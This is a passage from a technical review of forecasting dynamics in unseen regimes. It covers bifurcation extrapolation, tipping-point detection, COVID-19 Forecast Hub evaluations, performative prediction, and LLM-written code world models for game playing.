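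The start of the oscillations is the easier part. At an inflow of 1.1, disturbances die away at a rate of about 0.23 per unit of time, and at 0.8 the rate is only 0.005. A model that continues this trend will predict oscillations almost immediately below the training range. It can't find where they end in the same way, because the trend has to reverse in between. The end is also 0.38 below the training range, which is itself only 0.3 wide. Getting the second transition right is therefore much better evidence that the network learned how the inflow acts. (The diagrams that show both transitions come from the best run of each type, though the median errors also favour feature splitting.)

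In the Selkov model, adding sparse connections to feature splitting gave no consistent benefit. In the Lorenz system, feature splitting alone didn't prevent the failure, and combining it with sparse connections gave the lowest error.

Trede and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is possible without explicit knowledge of the true control parameters. Training doesn't require those parameters, but their tests used known values of ρ. To forecast the system at ρ = 29, they fitted a curve relating those values to the learned features, then extended it to 29. Without the known values, one could still vary the feature and discover that the system can become chaotic, but not the value of ρ at which it does.

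The parameter also has to vary in the training data. If every recorded outbreak had b = 0.15, the records wouldn't determine how the weights should change with b. And the method assumes that the parameter enters the equations in a single form, as b does in the SIR model. Trede and colleagues list SIR as meeting this condition but don't test SIR. They also don't compare their networks with methods that receive the parameter directly.

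### Giving the model the parameter

Chen and Inubushi (2026), in *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization*, tested such a method on the Lorenz system. They used a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which only the final layer, the readout, learns. They trained one readout at ρ = 23 and another at ρ = 24, on four trajectories that all settle at a fixed point. They then combined the two sets of weights as

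W = (1 − m) × W_23 + m × W_24.

Setting m to 0 or 1 gives one of the trained readouts. Setting m to 2 extrapolates the mixture beyond both, to what should be ρ = 25.

The model produced chaos. At ρ = 25, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and true distributions of the first variable was 0.00006, about the same as between two runs of the true equations from different starting points (0.00007). At ρ = 28, the divergence was 0.0015, about 20 times larger, though the distributions still looked much alike.

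Chen and Inubushi also derive an error bound for the mixed readout. If the trained readouts are off by at most e_23 and e_24, the mixture is off by at most

|1 − m| × e_23 + |m| × e_24 + (C/2) × |m(m − 1)|.

C measures how sharply the ideal readout curves as ρ changes. The last term is at most C/8 between the two training values, but it too grows outside them, reaching C at ρ = 25 and 10C at ρ = 28. The bound holds only if the ideal readout varies smoothly with ρ, even across the tipping point, and nobody can measure C in the new regime without data from that regime.

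Comparing distributions is reasonable for a chaotic system. Durstewitz and colleagues show that three runs of the Lorenz system from the same starting point soon separate with just 1% noise, so no model could predict individual trajectories for long. A forecast of the distribution can still be used to estimate, for example, how often a variable exceeds some level, but it would be of little use for deciding how a car should merge in the next five seconds.

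Success on the Lorenz system doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) cites several studies in which models with access to the control parameter predicted unseen regimes. It also cites Zhai and colleagues, who recently reported experiments in which models failed to predict an unseen collapse.

### Learning from many simulated transitions

A forecaster with no equations and only one short, noisy recording can still look for signs of an approaching bifurcation. Systems often recover more slowly from disturbances as they near one. If disturbances of constant strength v die away at rate k, the variance of the fluctuations is v/(2k), so slower recovery means larger fluctuations. For example, suppose random imported cases sustain a declining disease with transmission rate b and recovery rate g = 0.20. Then k = g − b, and a rise in b from 0.10 to 0.18 makes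 the variance five times as large.

This can reveal that a tipping point is near, but is less reliable for locating the point. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026), the estimated location fell within the tolerance in 21% to 91% of runs, depending on the system. Noise can also tip a system early, which *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) gives as the main reason some of its predictions came slightly later than the real transitions.

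Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a network called TipPFN to recognise such signs from examples. They generated about a million training tasks by coupling one of three standard bifurcations to randomly built systems of other variables. TipPFN learned to estimate how far the control parameter is from its critical value. It can also receive up to three other episodes from the same system as context.

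The table shows how well TipPFN distinguished episodes that were heading for a transition from those that weren't. The score, AUROC, is the probability that TipPFN gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen episode that was heading for a transition than to a randomly chosen one that wasn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| System | No context | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold bifurcation, a type used in training | 0.876 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
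| Epidemic model (SEIRx) | 0.582 | 0.822 | 0.905 |
| Atlantic Ocean circulation model, slow change | 0.853 | 0.898 | 0.940 |
| Atlantic Ocean circulation model, fast change | 0.257 | 0.782 | 0.913 |
| Compost model, fast change | 0.767 | 0.623 | 0.665 |
| Brain recordings before seizures | 0.674 | 0.361 | 0.816 |
| Average over all 15 datasets | 0.678 | 0.769 | 0.859 |

TipPFN's average with two episodes is well above the averages of the classical variance method (0.572) and TabPFN (0.670), a general-purpose network that received the same context. Sevinchan and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on these same datasets, so all the figures may be somewhat inflated.

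TipPFN did much worse without context. On the epidemic model it was only slightly better than guessing. On the ocean model with fast change it scored far below 0.5, so it usually gave the higher risk to the wrong episode. None of its training systems tipped because of fast change. Adding context largely corrected the rankings, but the context can include an episode in which the same system tipped. Such a forecast is few-shot and can't be made for a transition that has never happened before.

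### Known equations, simulations and new strategies

Explicit physical knowledge can give a fuller forecast than a warning of this kind. Someone who trusts the SIR equation and has measured b and g can predict both the tipping point and the 583,000 infections beyond it, without having recorded a growing outbreak. TipPFN's main output is the distance to the transition, and a city can't use that to estimate how many hospital beds it will need afterwards. But TipPFN needs no equation for the particular system, and a wrong equation can mislead badly, as SINDy's failure without the cubic term shows. Including every conceivable term in the library doesn't solve this, because the data then no longer determine which terms belong in the equation.

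The two approaches overlap because whoever writes the simulations decides which kinds of transition they contain. Durstewitz and colleagues call predicting unseen regimes intractable in general. They suggest simulating many transitions, inferring control parameters from data, and building in general assumptions, such as that control parameters change more slowly than the state. All of these add information that recordings of the old regime lack.

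Durstewitz and colleagues also concede that most tests of reconstruction methods use systems with few variables and no noise, but they add that the same training methods have worked on noisy, incomplete recordings of real systems, including brain activity and temperatures. In most of those cases, though, the model had to reproduce the regime in the recording, which is much easier than predicting one the recording doesn't contain.

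Other agents make this harder because they can change the form of the equations as well as a number in them. In the merging example, the control parameter is the rate at which drivers yield. A model trained in towns with rates from 0.7 to 0.9 could plausibly extend to a town with a rate of 0.5, where it would predict that a car making three attempts is refused all three times in one case out of eight. But drivers in the new town might take turns, so that the next driver always yields after a refusal. They would still yield half the time, but no car would be refused twice in a row. The old model can't predict this at any yield rate, because it treats each driver's decision as independent of the last one. It would need a new variable for what the previous driver did, which made no difference in the old towns.

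## Covid-19 forecasts: people who respond to the situation and to the forecast

The previous section's forecast of about 583,000 infections in a city of a million assumes that people carry on as normal. In New York City, daily visits to restaurants, shops and other places had dropped by 81% by 12 April 2020, according to mobile phone data used in *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2025). Some people probably stayed at home because of official restrictions, and others because they were afraid of the virus. A published forecast could also have kept people at home, which would have helped to change the outcome it was meant to predict.

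### How the Forecast Hub collected and scored forecasts

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Universities, companies, government agencies and individuals sent it forecasts every week, and the CDC published a forecast that combined them. By May 2022 the Hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

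The Hub evaluated its death forecasts in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022). For each place and week, a team submitted 23 quantiles of the number of deaths. If a model's 2.5% quantile is 40 and its 97.5% quantile is 160, its 95% prediction interval runs from 40 to 160. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every way in which policies, behaviour and the virus might change, but most models assumed a particular course of events. Only 7 of the 28 models in the evaluation explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

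From late July 2020, the Hub combined the forecasts by taking the median across all models at every quantile. Before that, it used the average. If three models predict 100, 120 and 400 deaths, the median is 120 and the average is 207. The Hub also ran a baseline that always predicts last week's number, with an interval based on the size of past week-to-week changes.

To score an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, Cramer and colleagues calculate

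(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

A lower score is better. Suppose 150 people die in a week. The baseline predicted 100, with a 95% interval from 40 to 160, so its score is 120, the width of the interval. A second model predicted 130, with an interval from 120 to 140. Its score is 420, which is the interval's width of 20 plus a penalty of 40 for each of the 10 deaths above the upper limit. The second model's central forecast was closer, but its score is much worse because its interval was too narrow. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores of 11 such intervals with the error of the median. Relative WIS compares a model's WIS with the baseline's, adjusted for the difficulty of what each team forecast.

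### Deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Over 79 weeks from April 2020, 18 of the 27 other models beat the baseline at forecasting deaths up to four weeks ahead. The combined forecast, or ensemble, had 39% less error than the baseline (a relative weighted interval score of 0.61). The best individual model scored 0.63, but only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes.

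Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, but the models' advantage over the baseline, which predicted no change, grew with the horizon. Eleven models had a lower average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) than the baseline at one week, and 19 did at four weeks. A forecast of no change is hard to beat one week ahead but soon becomes inaccurate, and the baseline's average WIS almost doubled, from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four. Two teams forecast deaths in all fifty states 20 weeks ahead. Their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated how far deaths might rise.

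The models generally predicted too few deaths while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. But Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on such periods. A model that predicted a surge every week would have predicted every real surge, but also surges that never happened.

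Case forecasts did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. As cases grew in the winter wave of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The last ensemble forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021, missed the reported numbers in most places even one week ahead. The CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts.

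Teams predicted increases most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, as one would expect from models that largely extend the recent trend. The baseline, which never predicts a change, beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wide enough to include many of the changes.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases, partly because they follow infections by several weeks. Many of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, and almost all the death models used case counts as an input. Case forecasts have no comparable early signal in ordinary health data, and they depend more on what people do after the forecast is made.

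### Behaviour, variants, policy and reporting

The infection rate b in the SIR model rises if people meet more often, a government lifts restrictions or a more infectious variant arrives. A 50% increase in contacts and a variant that is 50% more infectious produce the same curve at first. The forecast still depends on the cause, because people may become more careful once hospitals fill up, while the variant stays as infectious as it was. Reported cases can also change while infections stay constant. If tests detect 30% of infections instead of 20%, reported cases rise by half.

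Lopez and colleagues tested whether reporting errors explain their results. They left out weeks whose case counts officials later revised and, in a separate analysis, weeks with unusual jumps. The results hardly changed, so isolated reporting errors are an unlikely explanation, but gradual changes, such as the spread of home tests, could still have contributed.

New variants plausibly explain some of the failures in the Delta and Omicron waves. But the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes in November 2020, before Alpha, Delta or Omicron had spread in the United States. Behaviour, policy and the onset of winter are likely causes of that earlier failure. Their effects can't be separated using the Hub's records, because the models differed in many ways and some teams changed theirs over time. One could rerun the same model on the old data several times, each time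 adding one piece of information it had lacked, such as the true number of contacts, the dates of new restrictions or the spread of a variant. The addition that reduced the error most would suggest the main cause. The effects of voluntary changes and official orders would still be hard to tell apart, because people often become more cautious at about the time a government acts.

### The Lucas critique

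Economists had faced a similar problem decades earlier. Governments used large statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected that the relations in these models depended on decisions people had made under the old policies. People who expect a different policy may decide differently, in which case the old relations no longer hold. In a Markov game, this corresponds to the government adopting a new policy that changes the other agents' policies and therefore the induced dynamics.

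Suppose a household likes to eat out four times a month. In the past, the government closed restaurants without warning for the second half of a month, and the household ate out only twice. A model fitted to these records predicts that any such closure halves restaurant visits. The government then starts to announce closures two weeks ahead. The household moves all four meals to the first half of the month, and the closure no longer reduces its visits.

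The proposed remedy is to model what people want and what limits them, and to derive their behaviour from that. A model in which the household wants four dinners a month, but can have them only while restaurants are open, predicts both results. Modern macroeconomic models often derive spending, saving and production in this way, from the preferences of households and the technology of firms.

However, such a model can be wrong about the household's preferences. If the household eats out every Friday from habit and doesn't make up for a missed week, it will go out twice whether or not it has warning. The old statistical model would predict this correctly, unlike the model with explicit preferences. Preferences can also change. After several closures, the household may have learned to cook and want only two dinners out.

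The records from the unannounced closures fit both the monthly target and the Friday habit, so the remedy helps only if the modeller has other evidence of what stays the same.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

The Lucas critique concerns changes in policy, but a forecast can change behaviour too. In a Northeastern University article (2025), the epidemic modeller Alessandro Vespignani says that rain falls whether or not people open their umbrellas, but an epidemic spreads differently if people take precautions. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) formalised the general problem as performative prediction. They call a forecast stable if it still fits the data best after people have reacted to it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes such a forecast as a fixed point.

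For example, suppose that a city would have 100 hospital admissions a day if nobody expected any, and that every admission in the forecast leads to precautions that prevent half an admission. If the forecast is f, the outcome is

100 − 0.5 × f.

A forecaster who starts by predicting no admissions (f = 0) observes 100. She therefore predicts 100 next time, people take precautions, and only 50 admissions occur. If she keeps using the latest outcome as her next forecast, she then predicts 50, 75, 62.5 and so on. The forecasts settle near 66.7, where forecast and outcome agree. They alternate above and below that point, and each round halves the distance to it.

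If each forecast admission prevents one actual admission, the forecasts alternate between 100 and 0 forever. If it prevents 1.2, a forecaster who starts at 50 then predicts 40, 52, 37.6 and 54.9, each further from the stable value of about 45.5. She can fix this by adjusting her forecast less each time. Starting again from 50, if she moves only halfway from her old forecast to the latest outcome, she predicts 45, then 45.5, and settles almost at once.

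Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for repeated refitting to converge. Let ε be the largest distance by which the distribution of outcomes moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. Let β be the largest rate at which the slope of the loss, which measures the model's error, changes with the parameters or the data. Finally, let γ be a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. Refitting converges to a single stable point if

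ε < γ/β.

In the admissions example, β and γ are both 1 when the loss is half the squared error, so the condition holds if each forecast admission prevents less than one real admission.

The forecaster can also learn how people respond to her forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which a forecast affects only the outcome, and treats the forecast as one cause of that outcome. In the admissions example, a forecast of 0 led to 100 admissions and a forecast of 100 led to 50. If she knows that the response is linear, these two points are enough to find the line and directly calculate 66.7, the forecast that matches the resulting admissions. This is harder with real data because forecasters usually predict high numbers when an epidemic is getting worse, so high forecasts and high outcomes occur together even if higher forecasts make people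 more careful.

A stable forecast is not always the most accurate one. Suppose that larger forecasts also make people's reactions less predictable, so that admissions vary around 100 − 0.5 × f with a standard deviation of 0.5 × f. Refitting to the average outcome still leads to a forecast of 66.7, with a mean squared error of 1,111. A forecast of 60 is too low, since it leads to 70 admissions on average, but its mean squared error is 1,000, the smallest possible, because admissions vary less. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable forecast and the most accurate one are close together when people respond only weakly to the forecast.

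The difference is greater when a forecast makes itself come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecast can be well calibrated and still have the highest possible error. Suppose depositors react to a forecast so that the probability of a bank failure always equals the predicted probability. Every forecast is then calibrated. A forecast of 50% has the largest expected squared error, 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have none. Calibration gives no reason to choose the 0% forecast, which almost everybody would prefer.

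A health agency also wants fewer admissions, not just an accurate forecast. In the admissions example, a forecast of 100 leads to 50 admissions, about 17 fewer than the stable forecast does. But to get this reduction, the agency would have to publish a number it knew to be wrong, and if people noticed, they might stop responding to its forecasts.

We don't know how much any of this applied to the Hub. Cramer and colleagues mention that forecasts may affect decisions, and Lopez and colleagues note that case forecasts have been cited as a guide to personal risk, but neither evaluation measures the effect. People could also see case counts and crowded hospitals for themselves, so if they changed their behaviour after a gloomy forecast, the forecast may not have been the reason.

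### Several forecasters

If several forecasters publish, the public may respond to all of them. Suppose two forecasters predict f_1 and f_2, and the outcome is

100 − 0.6 × f_1 − 0.6 × f_2.

If one forecaster keeps her forecast fixed, the other can refit safely, because people respond to the refitted forecast with a strength of only 0.6. If both refit to the latest outcome at the same time, they always make the same forecast and the combined response is 1.2, so their forecasts move further and further from the stable value. As with the robotaxis at dark signals, a procedure that works for one can fail when several follow it. If people responded only to the average of the two forecasts, with a strength of 0.6, adding a second forecaster would not cause this problem.

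*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, cites several studies of this kind. One applies the theory to competing mortgage lenders, and another analyses how several learners can go from stability to chaos. In performative reinforcement learning, an agent's policy changes the transition function and the rewards. For instance, a navigation app that sends every driver down the same side street makes that street slow.

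### Treating the change itself as part of the state

In *Environment Shift Games*, Mey and Oliehoek (2021) propose predicting changes in the environment rather than refitting a model after they happen. They add "shift variables" to the state to represent whatever makes the environment change. The modeller works out which other variables affect a shift variable and which ones it affects, then predicts the shift variable and plans accordingly.

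In their traffic example, cars move according to one transition function at rush hour and another at other times, so the environment seems to change repeatedly to an agent that doesn't know the time. If the state includes the time of day, a single transition function covers both cases. In an epidemic, public caution could be a shift variable. Reported deaths, official orders and perhaps forecasts would affect how cautious people are, and their caution would affect how many contacts they have.

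Nobody knows exactly how people's caution develops, so Mey and Oliehoek let an imaginary opponent called nature control whatever the model can't predict, within limits the modeller sets. Their environment shift game is a Markov game in which the agents may see only part of the state. Nature gains whatever the decision maker loses, so the decision maker prepares for the worst case, as in Littman's minimax-Q.

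These limits largely determine how useful the result is. In the admissions example, suppose that each forecast admission prevents between 0.3 and 0.7 actual admissions. A forecast of 66.7 is then off by at most 13.3, and every other forecast could be off by more. If the number prevented can be anywhere from 0 to 2, the best forecast is 50, and it can be off by as much as 50.

Mey and Oliehoek present an idea and report no experiments. They acknowledge that such games are hard to solve, that learning the model is a major challenge, and that no method can anticipate a change that follows no pattern. A variable such as caution is harder to use than the time of day because nobody can observe it directly. Mey and Oliehoek also point out that an agent whose actions influence the shift could steer the environment to its own benefit, which raises ethical questions if the environment consists of people.

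### Epidemic models in which people react

Some epidemic models already include a variable much like public caution. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, add one to the SEIR model, which is the SIR model with an extra stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. Let x be the share of people who keep their distance. The infection rate is then b × (1 − x), and x changes at the rate

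dx/dt = x × (1 − x) × A,

where A is the advantage of keeping one's distance over not doing so. Distancing spreads when A is positive and declines when it is negative. A depends on how many people are infected and how many others are complying. When nobody is infected, A is negative, because distancing then has a cost and no benefit.

This is enough to produce waves. With the previous section's values, b = 0.3 and g = 0.2, infections stop growing once a third of people keep their distance, since 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. Almost everyone is still susceptible at that point. As infections fall, A turns negative, people distance less and a new wave can start. If distancing isn't worthwhile even when many people are infected, the model produces one large peak instead.

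A depends on four numbers, which Hong and colleagues estimate from hospital data. These numbers represent incentives, so the method resembles the remedy for the Lucas critique. The team tested it on artificial epidemics with known true values, using 60 days of data. In two scenarios with a single peak, the forecasts followed the true course closely, but the errors in the four estimates added up to more than 3, which is large because the absolute values of the true numbers add up to only about 4 or 5. In two scenarios with strong waves, the errors totaled only about 0.1, but the median forecast could miss the peaks.

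A good forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model's incentives match people's real ones. A model with the wrong incentives can forecast well until a new policy, such as paid sick leave, changes what people gain or lose by staying at home. Hong and colleagues also update their estimates as new data arrive and describe the incentives as changing over time. This may be realistic, since people tire of restrictions, but the remedy depends on incentives that stay fixed.

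### Does feedback improve real forecasts?

Hong and colleagues report that their model made more accurate short- and medium-term forecasts than a seasonal SEIR model without behaviour, using data from Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona in the first year of the pandemic. But a model without behaviour is easy to beat, because only immunity or the season can end a wave in it. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) found that such a model fitted New York City's first wave reasonably well but failed on the second. Beating the Hub's baseline or its ensemble would be stronger evidence. Hong and colleagues also take the properties of the disease from published research, some of which a forecaster in early 2020 would not have had.

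*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compares three ways to represent behaviour, using the first wave in nine places from Chicago to Jakarta. One model took changes in contacts from Google's mobility data, another moved people into and out of a cautious group, and the third reduced the infection rate as reported deaths rose. No model was best everywhere, but the one with a cautious group often forecast as well as or better than the one with mobility data, even though it had to predict behaviour without data on people's movements. This is encouraging for models in which people respond to the epidemic. But all three models included behaviour, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by leaving it out.

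The models also produced different estimates of R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. The three estimates for London were between 2.4 and 2.8, but for Santiago de Chile the model with mobility data estimated 4.2 and the other two estimated 1.9 and 1.8. An epidemic may slow in the same way with a very infectious virus and very careful people as with a less infectious virus and less careful people. The fitted curves look similar, but the models would predict very different outcomes if everyone stopped being careful.

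Zhang and colleagues' New York model uses data on how many people visit each kind of place, how crowded these places are and how long people stay. It holds these values fixed during the forecast, so predicted infections don't change behaviour. The team ran forecasts for 42 neighbourhoods from June to December 2020, using only case data from before each forecast date. One week ahead, the model usually beat versions without seasons or without separate data for each kind of place. Compared with a version whose behaviour data stayed at early June levels, it did better in winter but worse in summer.

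The model predicted more cases in New York that summer than occurred, an error Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to people going out more. One possible reason, based on Lucas's argument, is that a visit in July, perhaps with a mask or at an outdoor table, carried less risk than one in March. The team had estimated the effects of crowding and length of stay from spring data, so the model would have missed this change. More recent data on behaviour can therefore make a forecast worse if the relation between that behaviour and infection has changed.

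Feedback should matter more in longer-range forecasts, because people have more time to react. Hong and colleagues cite an analysis of the death projections that the CDC collected, in which models that predicted how people would respond tended to be more accurate in the long term. This is only an association, since the teams that modelled behaviour may also have differed in skill or data. Hong and colleagues also cite a 2024 review of Covid-19 models with behavioural feedback, which found that 68% of the studies fitted their model to real data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened.

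In all of these tests, people react only to infections, deaths or restrictions, not to the forecast itself. Most also use data from 2020, when few people were immune and no major new variants could explain a change in the curve. A more convincing test would run the same model with and without feedback during a new epidemic, publish both sets of forecasts in advance, and score them against a flat baseline at one, four and twelve weeks.

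## New games: inferring the rules during play

Covid forecasters kept correcting models they already had, but an agent playing a game with unfamiliar rules may have no model worth correcting. It then has to build one from the rulebook and a few sample moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model do this by writing the game as a Python program, which they call a code world model.

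The program contains functions that give the legal moves in any state, the next state after a move, what each player sees, and the rewards. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes it from the rules in plain English and the records of five games played with random moves. Each recorded move becomes a set of tests that check whether the program, given the recorded state and move, reproduces the next state and everything else in the record. If a test fails, the language model receives the program, the failed test and the error message, and writes a new version. This continues until the program passes every test or the language model has made 500 attempts.

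Monte Carlo tree search, the method KataGo uses, then uses the finished program to choose moves. It runs 1,000 simulations per move and usually evaluates new positions by playing them out at random, since it has no trained network. The language model does not help choose moves. The program does not change during a match, although the team hopes to let future versions learn during play.

### How one counterexample corrects a rule

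Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Another rule is "You may not take the same number twice." The language model interprets this to mean that players can't repeat their own last move.

In the first recorded game, Anna takes three stones, and the record lists Ben's legal moves as one or two. The program also allows three, because Ben hasn't moved yet, so the test fails. The language model then tries banning every number that either player has already used, and this version passes. In the second game, Anna takes one, Ben takes two, and the record lists Anna's legal moves as one or three. The new version allows only three, so it fails too. The real rule, which fits both records, is that a player can't repeat the opponent's last move.

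The corrected program can still be wrong about positions that the records don't contain. If Ben takes one stone and leaves one, Anna isn't allowed to take it and has no legal move. Suppose she loses under the real rules, but the program scores the game as a draw. A third of random games reach this position, so the chance that none of five recorded games reaches it is (2/3)^5, or 13%.

The error affects the first move. If Anna starts by taking three, she can force a win. Ben can't take three of the remaining four. If he takes one, she takes the last three. If he takes two, she takes one and leaves him unable to move. If she starts by taking two, Ben can force a win by taking one. The program scores both openings as draws, so the search can't use the scores to pick the winning one.

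### Four invented games and six known ones

Lehrach and colleagues tested their method on ten games, four of which they invented so that the language model couldn't have seen code for them in training. Generalised tic-tac-toe uses a six-by-six board and requires four in a row. Generalised chess has a five-by-five board and pieces that move differently from ordinary chess pieces. In Quadranto, two players try to catch each other on a four-by-four grid, and each sees only which quarter of the grid the other is in. In Hand of war, both players secretly choose one of three cards, and the higher card wins both.

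The table shows how the programs did on 10,000 moves from 100 new games, in which each player either moved at random or used search with the true rules. It also gives the results of 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

| Game | Hidden information | Tests passed on new games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 100% | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
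| Connect four | no | 100% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | no | 99.93% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | no | 100% | 182 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Generalised chess (invented) | no | 100% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto (invented) | yes | 100% | 166 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| Hand of war (invented) | yes | 98.1% | 68 | 118 | 14 | 16 |

A player forfeits if it doesn't give a legal move in time, and the test software didn't list the legal moves. The victories in backgammon and generalised chess therefore mainly show that Gemini couldn't keep to the rules, which the program does automatically. Connect four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search with a program plays well, because Gemini rarely or never forfeited those games. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer language models may play better without a program.

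The other three games have hidden information and scores instead of simple wins. In Bargaining, the agent with the program earned an average of 8.9 points a game, and Gemini earned 4.0. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, the agent did better than Gemini on average, but the results varied widely. In gin rummy, the programs passed only about three quarters of the tests on new games, even after 500 attempts. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's complicated scoring. The agent still beat Gemini, which forfeited nearly every game, but it forfeited 94% of its own games against an opponent that searched with the true rules. The claim that the method beats or matches Gemini in nine of the ten games counts gin rummy among the nine.

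When a game has hidden information, the agent also needs to guess what it can't see. The language model writes an inference function, which proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards and moves. The program replays this history to check whether it produces what the player saw. On new games, the function passed 98.6% of its tests in Quadranto, 93.6% in Hand of war and 54% in gin rummy.

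These programs came from practice records in which the hidden cards and moves were visible. When the team removed that information, the share of inference tests passed fell from 100% to 67% in Bargaining and from 98.6% to 95.2% in Quadranto. In Hand of war, however, the agent's record against Gemini improved to 95 wins and 67 losses. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the language model was now free to describe the game more simply. Fewer forfeits may also have helped, since they account for 50 of the agent's 118 losses in the table but none of these 67.

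### Passing every test and still losing

Backgammon also gives a reason to distrust high accuracy. According to the detailed results, the agent's programs made only about seven errors in 10,000 tests, but it lost 185 of 200 games to an opponent that used the same search with the true rules. The main text, however, describes the two as similarly good in every game. It is unclear whether those few errors caused the losses.

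*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a rare error in an agent's model of the rules can make it play worse. Aguilar Martín added a rule to generalised chess that the player with more material wins if a game reaches its move limit. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of those between agents that search. A program without the rule passed all its tests and was more than 98% accurate even in the positions that the search visited. But an agent whose rules had the same gap scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against an agent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the full rules.

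If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, and missing it costs c in win rate, the expected cost after testing on N random games is

c × (1 − r)^N.

Here c is 9.1 percentage points. With r = 0.025, there is an 88% chance that the rule never appears in five games, and the expected loss is 8 points. With 100 games, the chance falls to 8% and the expected loss to 0.7 points.

The formula assumes that the language model learns the rule once the records contain an example, which did not happen in Aguilar Martín's experiments. Language models from the GPT-5 family correctly programmed the rules he gave them but never inferred the missing rule from recorded moves, even when he chose the examples to show it. Repair worked in the stone game partly because the rulebook mentioned the rule, so the language model only had to interpret it correctly. Aguilar Martín concludes that a complete description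 helps more than additional examples.

It also helps to test the program on skilled play. In a small game he built to test this, a faulty inference function passed all 8,156 checks from random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault, in four of 8,190 checks. But this requires a planner that already knows how to play the real game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) also claims strong play without further training only if the program's rules are correct.

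### Correct rules and an unknown opponent

Even a perfect program gives only the transition function. Suppose Anna and Ben start with eight stones instead of seven. Anna then loses whatever she does if Ben plays perfectly, so her best move depends on the mistakes he is likely to make.

If Ben always takes as few stones as he can, Anna should take one. He then takes two, and she can force a win with the remaining five. If Ben always takes as many as he can, she should take three. He then takes two, and she takes the last three. Each opening loses against the other kind of player. Anna could learn which kind Ben is by watching him play a few games, but not by reading the rules.

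Lehrach and colleagues' agent doesn't learn its opponent's habits. Its search models the opponent as preferring moves that turn out well for the opponent in the simulations, and the playouts use random moves. The inference function only has to produce a history that fits what the player saw, so in Quadranto its tests wouldn't make it favour the corner where an opponent always hides. One could combine the program with a learned model of the opponent, such as the teammate models in StarCraft, without changing the rules.

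### Estimating a hidden parameter

An agent can also adapt without writing down any rules. *Adaptive World Models* (Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated walking robots while conditions such as the target speed or the mass of the robot's parts kept changing. The model treats the current conditions as a hidden parameter, a list of 20 numbers that it estimates from the last 20 transitions (each an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation). The world model and the policy both receive the estimate as input, so their weights can stay the same when the conditions change.

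A network turns each transition n into a suggested value x_n and a variance s_n², which is large if the transition reveals little. The model starts from a mean m_0 and a variance s_0². For one of the 20 numbers, the new variance s² and mean m are

1/s² = 1/s_0² + Σ_n 1/s_n²,

m = m_0 + s² × Σ_n (x_n − m_0) / s_n².

Suppose the number stands for a target speed of 6 metres a second, the starting mean is 0, and all the variances are 1. If every transition indicates 6, the estimate is 3 after one transition and 5.7 after 20. If the target then changes to −6, ten further transitions bring the estimate to 0, because the agent's memory now contains ten transitions that indicate 6 and ten that indicate −6. The robot therefore briefly aims for a speed of 0, although the target was never 0.

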